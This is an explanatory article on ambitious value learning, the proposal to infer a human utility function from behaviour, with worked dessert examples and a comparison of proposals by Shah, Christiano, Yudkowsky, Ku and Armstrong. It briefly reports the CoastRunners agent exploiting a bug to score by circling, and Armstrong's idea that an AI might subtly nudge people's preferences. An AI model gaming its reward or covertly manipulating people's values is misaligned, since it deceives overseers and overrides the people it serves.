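# Ambitious value learning: inferring a human utility function from behaviour

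## What ambitious value learning proposes

Ambitious value learning proposes that an AI system get its goal by inferring a utility function from how people behave. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for better ones. The system would then act to maximise the function's expected value. The proposal is called "ambitious" because the function must capture what people care about in general, well enough that an AI maximising it could make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

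Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the proposal in these terms in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), part of a series of posts called *Value Learning*. He told a commenter that he would argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. The distinction between ambitious and narrow versions comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the ambitious extreme as an AI that could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person's death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Narrower versions learn the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as putting an appointment in the diary.

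The motive is that people are bad at writing goals down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. The designers had written a simple goal, and the system pursued exactly that. Human values are much harder to write down than the goal of a boat race. But machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of wrong ones, so Shah thought suitable data might pick out a goal that nobody could produce by thinking hard.

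### Defining good behaviour without computing it

Shah offers ambitious value learning as an answer to what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour that people would want to see from an AI system. The definition need not be practical to compute. Perfect play in chess, for example, can be defined as searching every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move, though no computer can do this. Similarly, a specification in Shah's sense may require infinite computing power or an unlimited number of questions to a human, provided that it would settle in principle what the system does. Researchers at DeepMind, in a classification that Analytics India Magazine summarised, separate the ideal specification (what people wish for) from the design specification (what the builders write into the system). Shah wants a design specification that exactly matches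 the ideal one. Getting a real machine to follow it would be further work, which he counts as the full AI safety problem.

The proposal also assumes that the AI contains an explicit utility function and chooses whatever maximises that function's expected value. Designers could write the function by hand or learn it from data, but either way it is a separate, identifiable part of the AI. It may depend on the whole history of the world, so an outcome reached by fraud can score lower than the same outcome reached honestly. Shah assumes this design without arguing for it, but notes the justifications that others usually give: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which anyone whose choices obey certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility; AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power; and the practice of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial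 and error to collect as much reward as it can.

Shah then assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. The second assumption is the stranger one, because it lets the AI put a person in any simulated environment, with any false memories of how they got there, and observe what the person does. Shah added a sentence to make this explicit after a commenter asked whether "data about human behaviour" meant this or just observing people in real situations, and warned that many readers would find the simulated version surprising.

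Because every situation is open to experiment and search is unlimited, Shah can ignore several problems that would trouble a real system. A real system might start acting on its utility function before the learning had settled. It might meet conditions unlike those it had learned from, in which the function no longer holds (distributional shift). Or the learning might get stuck at a mediocre answer that no small adjustment improves (a local minimum). If nobody can extract a good utility function even under these idealised conditions, better engineering will not help. A positive result would be weaker evidence, because a real system would still face all the practical problems.

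In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah gives an economic reason for wanting AI to outperform people, even though a machine that did only what a sensible person would do sounds safe enough. If safe methods stop at human performance, developers will probably turn to unsafe methods that exceed it.

### Rewards, policies and planners

The proposal's technical ancestor is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. These rewards add up to utility over time. The system looks for the policy, a complete description of what to do in every state, that collects the most reward over time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of the rewards R(s, a) it earns at each step, with a discount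 factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In IRL, the observer starts with the policy, or recordings of some behaviour, and a model of how actions change the world, then looks for the reward function that best explains the agent's behaviour.

Their running example is a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer could write the reward by hand, giving +1 for an action that reduces the difference between the two cars' speeds near the junction and −1 for one that increases it. That captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and not cutting in too close in front of the car behind. Each added consideration needs its own weight and more tuning. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist, and those drivers have already weighed these considerations against each other.

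Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he was thinking of computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify, and he argued that a reward function transfers to new settings better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward function still defines the learner's goal. This is important for ambitious value learning, which has to infer what people would want in circumstances no one has yet met.

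Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the reward functions that would make it so. This large set even includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, since every policy is equally good under it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible, which a standard optimisation method can find efficiently. They presented this as a natural heuristic, since the behaviour itself is no evidence that the function with the widest margin is the right one.

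Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ordering of policies. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments resolves most of the rest. The method has also had practical successes. In the best-known early application, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, and used the inferred reward function to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

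People are not usually experts performing a well-defined task, and treating their behaviour as optimal leads to odd conclusions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah gives the example of a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically at the end and still misses a paper deadline. An observer who assumes that the student is optimising well has to infer something like a fondness for missing deadlines, and an AI that adopted this goal would help the student miss the next one.

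Armstrong and Mindermann describe such cases by adding a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy and contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. If R is what the person wants, p is the planner and π is the policy, then p(R) = π. The student has a sensible R and a bad p, which together produce a missed deadline. An observer sees only π. Ng and Russell could infer R from π because they assumed p was a perfect optimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumptions about p, any reward function is compatible with any policy.

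### A worked example: cake or fruit

Most work on IRL since then has fixed p as a planner that is not quite perfectly rational, usually the Boltzmann-rational planner, which picks better options more often but doesn't always pick the best. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(b × value), where the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The constant b sets how reliably the person picks better actions. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), b = 0 produces uniformly random choices, and as b grows without limit the choices approach perfect rationality.

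The exponential formula can be derived from a simple model of choice. Suppose each option has a true utility, the person perceives each utility with some random error, and they take whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the exponential formula exactly, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. This model remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of outputs from an AI model and developers fit a reward function to their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it that way, with b usually a fixed number representing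 the overall noisiness of the feedback.

Now take a person who has a choice of cake or fruit after dinner, and who picks cake on 7 evenings out of 10. The model for two options is

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_cake − u_fruit)))

where u_cake and u_fruit are the utilities of the two desserts. Setting P(cake) to 0.7 and rearranging gives

b(u_cake − u_fruit) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The result is positive. The model also assumes that b is positive, so u_cake is larger than u_fruit, and this person's inferred preference is for cake.

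The data determine only the product of b and the difference in utility. A reliable chooser with a slight preference for cake (b = 10, a difference of 0.085) would choose it as often as an erratic one with a stronger preference (b = 1, a difference of 0.85). Ten evenings are also too few for a precise estimate. The standard error on the 0.85 is about 0.69, so an indifferent person could easily have produced the same record. Shah's idealisation removes this sampling error, since it lets one treat 70 per cent as the exact long-run rate.

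Under the model, cake is the better choice every evening, so the three fruit evenings must be errors. An AI that maximised the inferred utility function would serve cake on all ten. But if the person is trying to give up sugar and gives in most nights, the seven cake evenings are the errors, and the right dessert is fruit. Observing ten thousand evenings, with cake on 7,000 of them, would cut the standard error to about 0.02 but would not help distinguish the two cases.

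### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano had described this difficulty in general terms in 2015, when he considered a broad approach to controlling AI. The AI would watch what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to improve the world by those preferences, asking questions along the way. He thought researchers could start building such systems at once, and he called the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety. But he also thought it rested on the optimistic assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the real values that the human is imperfectly pursuing.

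To isolate that assumption, Christiano removed everything else that might make the task hard. Suppose the AI has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, stored as a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is then to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." This is the *easy* goal inference problem, because there is nothing left to learn about behaviour and the answer need only be roughly right. The answer need not even be a utility function. Christiano judged the problem wide open, and still very tough when the human is imaginary and makes simple decisions in a toy universe. Shah treats it as the same problem as ambitious value learning with infinite computing power and data.

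Christiano's argument begins with the table's predictive accuracy. Machine learning researchers normally judge a model of a person by how accurately it predicts, and by that measure the table is perfect. An AI that acts on it will do exactly what the person would have done, choosing cake on seven evenings and fruit on three. Such an AI only imitates the person, and better prediction can't take it beyond imitation because the table's predictions are already perfect.

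To do better than the person, the AI has to override some entries in the table, but the table doesn't show which ones. Christiano calls the missing piece an error model (elsewhere it is usually called a mistake model). By specifying which parts of the behaviour to throw out, it implicitly specifies which to keep, and so largely defines what the person wants. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Assuming perfect rationality is the limiting case, in which no entry counts as a mistake. As Shah points out in the interview, an AI that optimises the resulting reward function only recovers human performance.

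Imitating an expert is still useful, because a copy could work faster than the original and never tire. Christiano grants that IRL is a powerful way to match an expert, but he is concerned with decisions that need to be better than those of any available human. Running the same judgement faster does not correct its mistakes.

The table also records what the person would answer to any question, so one could look up the reply to "Would you rather be eating fruit?" If the reply is yes, it conflicts with the person's choice of cake on seven evenings. Trusting the reply over the behaviour may well be right, but somebody has to supply that assumption about where people make mistakes.

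An AI can't learn the right mistake model from data just by improving its predictions, because different combinations of preferences and mistakes can predict the same behaviour. For example, a person who likes cake but sometimes slips and a person who wants fruit but usually gives in can make the same choices every evening. A better measure is what Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error, which compares how much the observed agent's policy and the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward function each earn under the true reward function. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation, where the programmer wrote the true reward function, but not for a real person, whose reward function is what the AI is trying to find out.

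The remaining option is to write the mistake model by hand. The models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple, ranging from random noise in the observations to the Boltzmann model, in which choices are random but better actions are more likely. He objected that humans are not rational agents with some noise added. Human decisions come from a complicated set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be "reproductive success", which is not the answer researchers wanted. He doubted that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Nine years later, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argued that the Boltzmann model, though useful, cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally.

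The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. A perfect predictor yields only imitation almost by definition. The claim that nobody can write an adequate mistake model is a judgement about psychology, and Christiano gives reasons for it but no proof. He allowed that enough progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but thought it much more likely to show that the question had not been well defined.

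He also conceded that the problem can be solved in small domains. When people behave nearly rationally and make simple errors, a crude model of their mistakes is good enough. He expected the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those tasks extend well beyond any simple domain.

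## Building in a rule for separating values from mistakes

If a record of behaviour cannot show which parts of it are mistakes, the AI's designers have to supply a rule for identifying them. They can do so without writing down anyone's values. They decide which of a person's words and actions count as evidence and how the AI should interpret them, and the AI learns the rest from data. The hardcoded structure is the part that the designers fix in advance and that no data can change.

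The dessert calculation already included a rule for separating values from mistakes. By using the Boltzmann formula with a positive b, the observer assumed that people mostly choose what they prefer. The ten evenings supplied only the number 0.85. If the person had chosen fruit more often, the answer would have changed sign, but the observer would still have assumed that the person wants whichever dessert they pick more often.

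A commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* doubted that this division of labour gains much. The commenter pointed out that "consult the data" is a longer instruction than it looks, because it has to cover what counts as the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to choose among the many goals that fit the same actions. The commenter expected whoever specified all that to get it wrong, just as they would have got the goal wrong. Shah agreed with most of this. Still, a rule for finding values might be much easier to get right than the values themselves, and the proposals below all depend on that hope.

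### Learning only from the lives a person would choose

Shah first used the phrase "hardcoded structure" in the same discussion, about a suggestion from Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety. Dai had begun by objecting to Shah's idealised data. He argued that someone with false memories of a different life becomes a different person with different values, so observations from thousands of simulated lives need not fit one consistent utility function. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and starting every simulation from the present. He added that if experience does change people's values in this way, this is a problem for any plan in which an AI maximises expected utility, not just for ambitious value learning.

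Dai thought the situation might not be that bad, and sketched a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the AI studies the person as they are now and learns only how they want their life to go while they are still working out what they value. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and some help from the AI with philosophical problems, with safeguards and no powerful system pushing them towards a conclusion. In the second stage, the AI uses these preferences to work out a probability distribution over the future lives the person would prefer, and learns the full utility function from those lives alone.

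Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning. The AI still starts with the complete human policy but pays attention to a very small part of it: what the person says now about how they want to live, and what they do in the lives that follow from that. Designers hardcode this restriction, which Shah compared to the search procedure built into the Go program AlphaGo Zero, though he called the analogy mediocre. He thought this structure implied a mistake model in which people may be wrong in anything they do, except when they talk about how they want their life to go.

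That description leaves out an assumption in the second stage, where the AI has to treat the person's behaviour in the preferred lives as evidence of what they value. People make mistakes in good surroundings too, so designers must either treat the conclusions people reach in those lives as correct or supply another mistake model. They also have to decide what to do if the person's values differ from one preferred life to another. In a later exchange under the post, Shah accepted that a person may end up with different goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. The other commenter agreed, but hoped that the order of arguments would rarely decide whether something he now considers very important stays important.

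Shah thought Dai's mistake model was better than most and could work, but that it could also be wrong about people. In his example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, when they might be better off letting the AI make arguments to them about what they care about. An AI with Dai's structure would take the request at face value and not make those arguments.

Dai did not defend the rule, saying that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go and that it seemed a stretch to describe his proposal as assuming otherwise. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he did not know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely and with good results. If he knew how, he might well allow it, to save himself the trouble of working out his values alone. Shah agreed that the mistake model was incorrect and that the AI would therefore not infer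 the true utility function, but said it might still infer one close enough to produce a great future.

Neither of them had a way to tell how close is close enough. But there is some reason to prefer that the AI err by respecting a wish to be left alone, since the person then misses some good arguments, whereas an AI that wrongly overrides the wish may end up learning values that it put there itself. The second stage would not reveal this, because the person would sincerely hold those values.

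### The cake example with a different rule

Suppose the person who eats cake on seven evenings out of ten also says every morning that they would like fruit that night. The record now contains ten statements and ten choices.

If only the evening choices count, the inferred preference is for cake, as before. If only the morning statements count, and the person makes them without error, then u_fruit is larger than u_cake. The seven evenings of cake then count as errors, and an AI that maximises the inferred utility function serves fruit on all ten evenings. The data are the same in both cases, but the 70 per cent figure now describes the person's planner, specifically how often they give in, rather than their utility function.

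A designer who trusts neither source completely could mix them. Suppose that each evening choice counts as one observation and each morning statement as w observations, and that the Boltzmann formula is then applied to the totals. Fruit gets 3 + 10w observations and cake gets 7, so

b(u_fruit − u_cake) = ln((3 + 10w) / 7).

With w = 1 this is about 0.62 in favour of fruit. With w = 0 it is −0.85, the original answer. The sign changes at w = 0.4, so the AI will serve cake if its designer gives a statement a third of the weight of a choice, but fruit if the designer gives it half. Observing more evenings and mornings in the same proportions leaves the threshold at 0.4 and doesn't help the designer choose w.

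Reading the statements as error-free also has a drawback, because ten identical statements rank fruit above cake without showing how much better fruit is. An AI needs to know how much better it is to trade dessert against other things, or to decide whether a small chance of something much better is worth a risk. It would have to get this information from further questions or from another assumption.

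Dai's procedure goes further than either rule. The person might say in the morning that they would like to live for three months without cake in the house and then see how they feel. The AI would simulate those months and learn from the desserts the person chooses at the end. If they now choose fruit nine times out of ten, the AI concludes under this structure that they wanted fruit. But three months of fruit may have given them a taste for it, which is a small-scale version of Dai's original worry about life experiences.

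### Trusting people's judgement after they have improved

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written fourteen years before this exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) proposed a similar structure for the whole of humanity. He starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was.

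Here the AI has to add only one fact to Fred's mind. In Yudkowsky's full proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, could think faster and better, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Each condition removes a different kind of mistake. More knowledge corrects Fred's choice of box. Becoming more like the person he wishes to be matters when Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Someone who eats cake but wants to be a person who doesn't has a milder form of the same conflict.

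Designers would choose two things in advance: the procedure for turning a description of a person's brain into a volition, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, and whose brains to apply it to, namely those of everyone alive. The AI would learn what is in people's minds and where the extrapolation leads. Where the improved versions of these people agree strongly enough, the system would treat their judgement as correct, including their judgement of the dynamic, which they could rewrite or abolish.

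Somebody has to write the first version of the rule, because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The AI cannot find out what "wiser" means by asking what people would mean by it if they were wiser. It can ask what they would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, and use the answer in the next round, but its designers must first define "knew more" and "thought faster" in engineering terms. Giving a process the right name does not ensure that its definition is right. Yudkowsky points out that one could use the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

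LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it is very difficult to implement, and human values may not converge. To support the first, it quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In his essay, Yudkowsky says this about writing the dynamic as an ordinary computer program, and he proposes teaching a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolation instead. That is a different task, but he doesn't show that anyone can do it, and he leaves the technical side out of the essay.

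His answer on convergence is more definite. If the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt has to fail visibly and safely.

This deals with disagreement, but people might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters. He accepts that this could happen under his proposal, but he refuses to add a list of rights to prevent it, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity and because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights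 wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

The Last Judge is a second mistake model, and it conflicts with the first. Extrapolation was meant to correct for the ignorance and haste of present-day people, but the Last Judge is one of them and can veto the result. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem, imagining someone from 1800 who inspects the America of 2000 and recoils from much of what later generations would count as progress. He thought a theory of safe AI would eventually settle whether the judge was necessary.

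Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal precisely using just one person. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for schemes that specify how to find the right goal without stating it.) *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that designers model a single human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function U is whatever function the brain comes up with at the end. This defines U in the way that "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number, and a capable AI might estimate it. *Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital article, gives a simpler version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the person would judge it after idealised reflection.

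In this structure, designers fix the brain model and the environment in which it thinks. The data serve to make the model accurate, and the AI then has to work out what the simulated person would conclude. Whatever that person finally concludes counts as correct. The scheme has an advantage over ordinary IRL because nobody has to model the mistakes people make in daily life. The seven cake evenings are only memories, which the simulated person can approve of or regret.

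Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think that he had solved the problem of controlling AI. He later mentioned two concerns: that an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the definition depends on the decisions of hypothetical humans who are very unlike real ones.

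June Ku, who wrote MetaEthical.AI, a formal specification of an ethical goal for AI, presses the second concern in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). Christiano's scheme simulates the whole person, including their biases. After a few centuries the simulated person may be wiser, but their moral blind spots may also have become entrenched, the strange conditions may have driven them subtly mad, or their values may no longer reflect the original person's. Christiano proposed letting the reflection run long enough that it could be expected to have converged. This helps if the person keeps changing their mind, but not if they settle firmly on a mistake.

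### Looking for values inside the brain

The alternative in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) is to find the part of a person that reasons about values and extrapolate from that part alone. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The specification is a program, written in a language based on set theory, that takes these models as inputs and returns a utility function.

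The program first has to find beliefs and preferences in the brain's physical states. It looks for a decision algorithm that the brain can be said to run, meaning a description of the brain as something with degrees of belief, preferences and rules for acting on them. An algorithm passes the test if translating the brain's state into beliefs and preferences and then applying the algorithm gives the same result as letting the brain change physically and then translating its new state. Many algorithms might pass. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's outline of late 2019, the program selects the one that also compresses the brain's workings well, explains as much of them as possible, and makes the person's beliefs and choices coherent and rational.

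The second step uses what Ku calls higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide. The person's rational utility function is the one they would arrive at if they followed these preferences better than they do now. To estimate it, the program simulates every way the person might continue. It gives more weight to continuations that are more likely, whose decisions better satisfy the higher-order preferences, and in which the person's values have not drifted for unrelated reasons. Another formula combines the results, first for each person and then across people.

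So the higher-order criteria have the same authority as the stated wish about one's life in Dai's proposal. A person's other criteria can override a criterion, but a first-order desire, such as the desire for cake, never can.

One commenter on the outline asked how Ku would tell a distortion from a genuine value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects this definition to cover noise, biases and mere associations, and the program does not list them. The same habit can therefore be a distortion in one person but not in another, if their criteria differ. But this depends on the first step having found the right criteria, and that step favours decision algorithms that make the person look rational. The observer who concluded that the procrastinating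 student must like missing deadlines relied on a similar preference. Ku's program is less likely to make this error because the algorithm has to match the causal processes in the brain as well as the visible behaviour. When several algorithms match equally well, though, the program still chooses the one that makes the person look most rational.

Others objected that the assumptions make the scheme unworkable. Ku replied that only the complexity measure was uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, but conceded that the running time might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". A practical AI would use rough methods and ordinary data about people, and the program would define what those methods approximate. At the time, about 42 per cent of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Writing everything out in code also made errors easier to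 find. A reader noticed that the program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to have it rank gambles instead. The error-free morning statements in the cake example also leave out how much better one outcome is than another.

Ku considers it cleaner and more elegant to extrapolate from the reasoning process than from the "contradictory kludgy mess" of a whole brain. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, published the same year, starts with that mess. He wants an adequate synthesis and warns that looking for an elegant one could be dangerous if it sacrifices real preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of IRL in which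 people build in the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis and leave most of the inference to the AI.

Armstrong had already proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone is not enough to determine preferences, so he defines them by what goes on in people's heads. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison someone makes within their own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The AI would have to identify these comparisons in the brain and work out what in the world they refer to. It would then sort them into preferences about the world, preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, and preferences about preferences, such as wanting one's moral views to be simple. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the next step as working down from the highest level, combining the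 preferences at each level and updating the procedure before moving to the level below.

Designers fix the definition of a partial preference, the categories, and an initial method of combining partial preferences. Preferences about preferences can modify this method only in specified ways. Armstrong insists on this limit because such preferences can reinforce themselves. For example, a wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a procedure that placed no limit on it might let it override all other preferences.

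The AI learns the preferences and their weights. It treats the comparisons in people's mental models as real preferences, without assuming that the factual beliefs that go with them are true. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI records happiness and respect as what he wants. If he is deluded about what the relationship would bring, the AI steers him away from it. This is the same problem as Fred's box, except that the AI is now acting against a choice the man would probably defend.

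The main objection is that partial preferences cover very little. A commenter who valued positive conscious experiences could not see how an AI would extend that preference to every possible universe, because nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having such an experience. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could generalise the preferences. He replied that this problem belonged to an earlier step in his agenda, working out what mental concepts refer to, though moving it there does not make it easier. He agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

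Armstrong also expected any real AI to compute only a poor approximation of the ideal utility function, since the ideal involves millions of preferences that the person has never formed, but he argued that even this would avoid disasters. For example, an AI might consider abolishing human relationships because they are sometimes painful. People can see at once that nearly everyone's preferences rule out total loneliness, and a very intelligent AI could see it too. Another commenter objected that this argument uses the AI's intelligence to defend a procedure that is separate from the AI. Armstrong replied that he was assuming the AI already had the ideal procedure as its definition of human preferences and was doing its best to approximate it. On that assumption the argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address errors in the definition itself. Armstrong put the chance that this route to safe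 AI was possible at 10 per cent or a little more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95 per cent.

Armstrong's agenda also leads to a different answer to Shah's question about manipulation. People's preferences are inconsistent, so someone who hears from an AI what their true preferences are may reject the answer simply because it came from a machine. Armstrong thought that designers who were confident the inferred utility function was safe might want the AI to nudge people's preferences subtly towards it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Dai's procedure would treat the wish not to be manipulated as part of the evidence for how a person wants to live, while Armstrong would allow the AI to treat it as an impulse and work around it.

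Designers choosing between these rules would like a standard to judge them by. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter noted that Shah seemed to assume there was a best mistake model, and that people could grow steadily more confident they had found it. The commenter found this idea obscure and expected that people would always worry about making some mistake by a standard they could not properly describe, though he allowed that another discovery like that of cognitive biases might improve their thinking. Shah confirmed that he was assuming a best mistake model exists, but said that it need not be independent of human judgement.

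## How narrower kinds of value learning differ

An AI that only has to help with the tasks in front of it may not need a very good mistake model. Methods for building this kind of AI are called narrow value learning, a term with two definitions. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?*, a later post in his series, defines it as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting the result to hold in new circumstances. Christiano's definition, in the Arbital article on ambitious and narrow value learning, is based on what the AI learns, namely a person's subgoals and instrumental values (things they value as means to something else).

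Shah's and Christiano's definitions may differ on whether an AI that only imitates people counts as narrow value learning. Shah's definition considers only behaviour, so a program that mimics a person's actions counts if it behaves well, even if it contains no representation of a goal. A commenter thought that Christiano's definition excluded such a program. Shah had meant the two definitions to describe the same thing, and he wasn't sure that Christiano's did exclude it, because a mimic good enough to be useful would probably have to learn people's subgoals.

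Shah and Christiano also set the upper limit of narrow value learning in different places. Shah ranks methods by the range of situations they can handle, from learning which food someone likes to working out their life goals and helping with them. A method that behaved well in every possible situation would amount to ambitious value learning plus some way of producing that behaviour in practice. For Christiano, an AI could learn every subgoal in a person's working life and still be narrow, as long as it did not replace those subgoals with very different ones meant to serve the person better.

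### Scope and feedback

A reader of Shah's series suggested that "narrow" covered two separate questions: how many of a person's values the AI tries to learn, and whether it depends on continuing feedback. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Learns from data collected beforehand | Keeps learning from the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Some of a person's goals** | Imitation learning; IRL in one domain | Instruction following; assistance games built so far |
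| **Everything a person values** | Ambitious value learning as Shah defines it | An assistance game with no limit on what the person might want |

An imitation learner copies a demonstrator, so it has the same ceiling as Christiano's lookup table. IRL in one domain infers a reward function first, but Shah regards most of it as imitation too, since the early algorithms aimed to match features of the demonstration. Inferring a reward function lets the AI learn from less data and generalise a little. It can also change what the AI does when it can't copy everything. Suppose a secretary arranges half of all meetings by email and half by phone, and the AI can predict the emails but not the calls. An imitation learner would still try to arrange half the meetings by phone, and would garble the calls. An IRL system can infer that email must be a reasonably good method and use it every time, a point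 that a commenter on Shah's post made in general terms.

Instruction following depends on feedback because the person sees each result before giving the next instruction. The AI can exceed the person's own abilities, since people can often judge work they could not do themselves. Assistance games, which model the person and the AI as two players with a shared goal, could go in either row, depending on how wide a range of goals the designers allow.

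Shah replied to the reader that an AI that has learned only narrow goals and acts on its own for centuries will eventually fail unless it keeps getting feedback, because the person's instrumental values will change.

### One appointment, two approaches

Suppose the appointment in Christiano's example is with the person's manager on Tuesday, to ask for a promotion, and the person does not want to inconvenience anyone. A narrow learner infers the day, the people involved, and the wish not to inconvenience anyone. It compares the two calendars and books two o'clock. If Tuesday is a public holiday, it suggests Wednesday. Christiano allows this kind of correction because the person would immediately recognise the error. The learner may still surprise the person by booking over an hour that they keep free for lunch but have never marked in the calendar.

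An ambitious learner would also try to work out why the person wants the promotion. From years of messages, it might infer that they want security for their family and time with their children, and that people in the new job work most weekends. It might then not book the appointment and start looking for a different employer for them. Christiano expects an ambitious learner to behave in this sort of way. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals radically different from the person's own if it thinks they serve what the person really wants.

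The person can check the narrow AI's work by looking at a calendar. The ambitious AI could be right, but checking its decision would require knowing how two different careers would turn out.

### Why a crude mistake model can be enough

Suppose the narrow AI uses the Boltzmann model from the cake example. It sees that most of the person's past meetings were at eight in the morning and infers that the person likes early starts, although colleagues chose those times. The AI books a meeting for eight, the person moves it to eleven, and the AI learns from the change. Its model of the person was badly wrong, but fixing the booking took only a few seconds. This works because the booking mistake was small, the person saw it before it mattered, and the AI accepted the correction.

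Accepting corrections relies on a simple model of human mistakes, in which people may choose badly but can recognize a bad result. This assumption is usually true for meeting times.

The ambitious version can't rely on any of these conditions. An error in its utility function affects every decision it makes, and some of the consequences may take decades to appear. If the person objects, the AI uses the same faulty model to decide whether the objection expresses their values or is another mistake. It also has to judge situations that nobody has faced. Shah points out that people have not yet developed criteria for judging those situations, so the AI can't infer a settled opinion from their behaviour.

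Elsewhere in the series, Shah compares ambitious value learning to a self-driving car that must travel from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. Its designers would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car before it set off, and small errors would add up over the journey. A car with sensors needs only a rough plan because it can correct its course. Shah admits that the comparison is imperfect because the car's designers know where Los Angeles is, while people do not fully know what they want.

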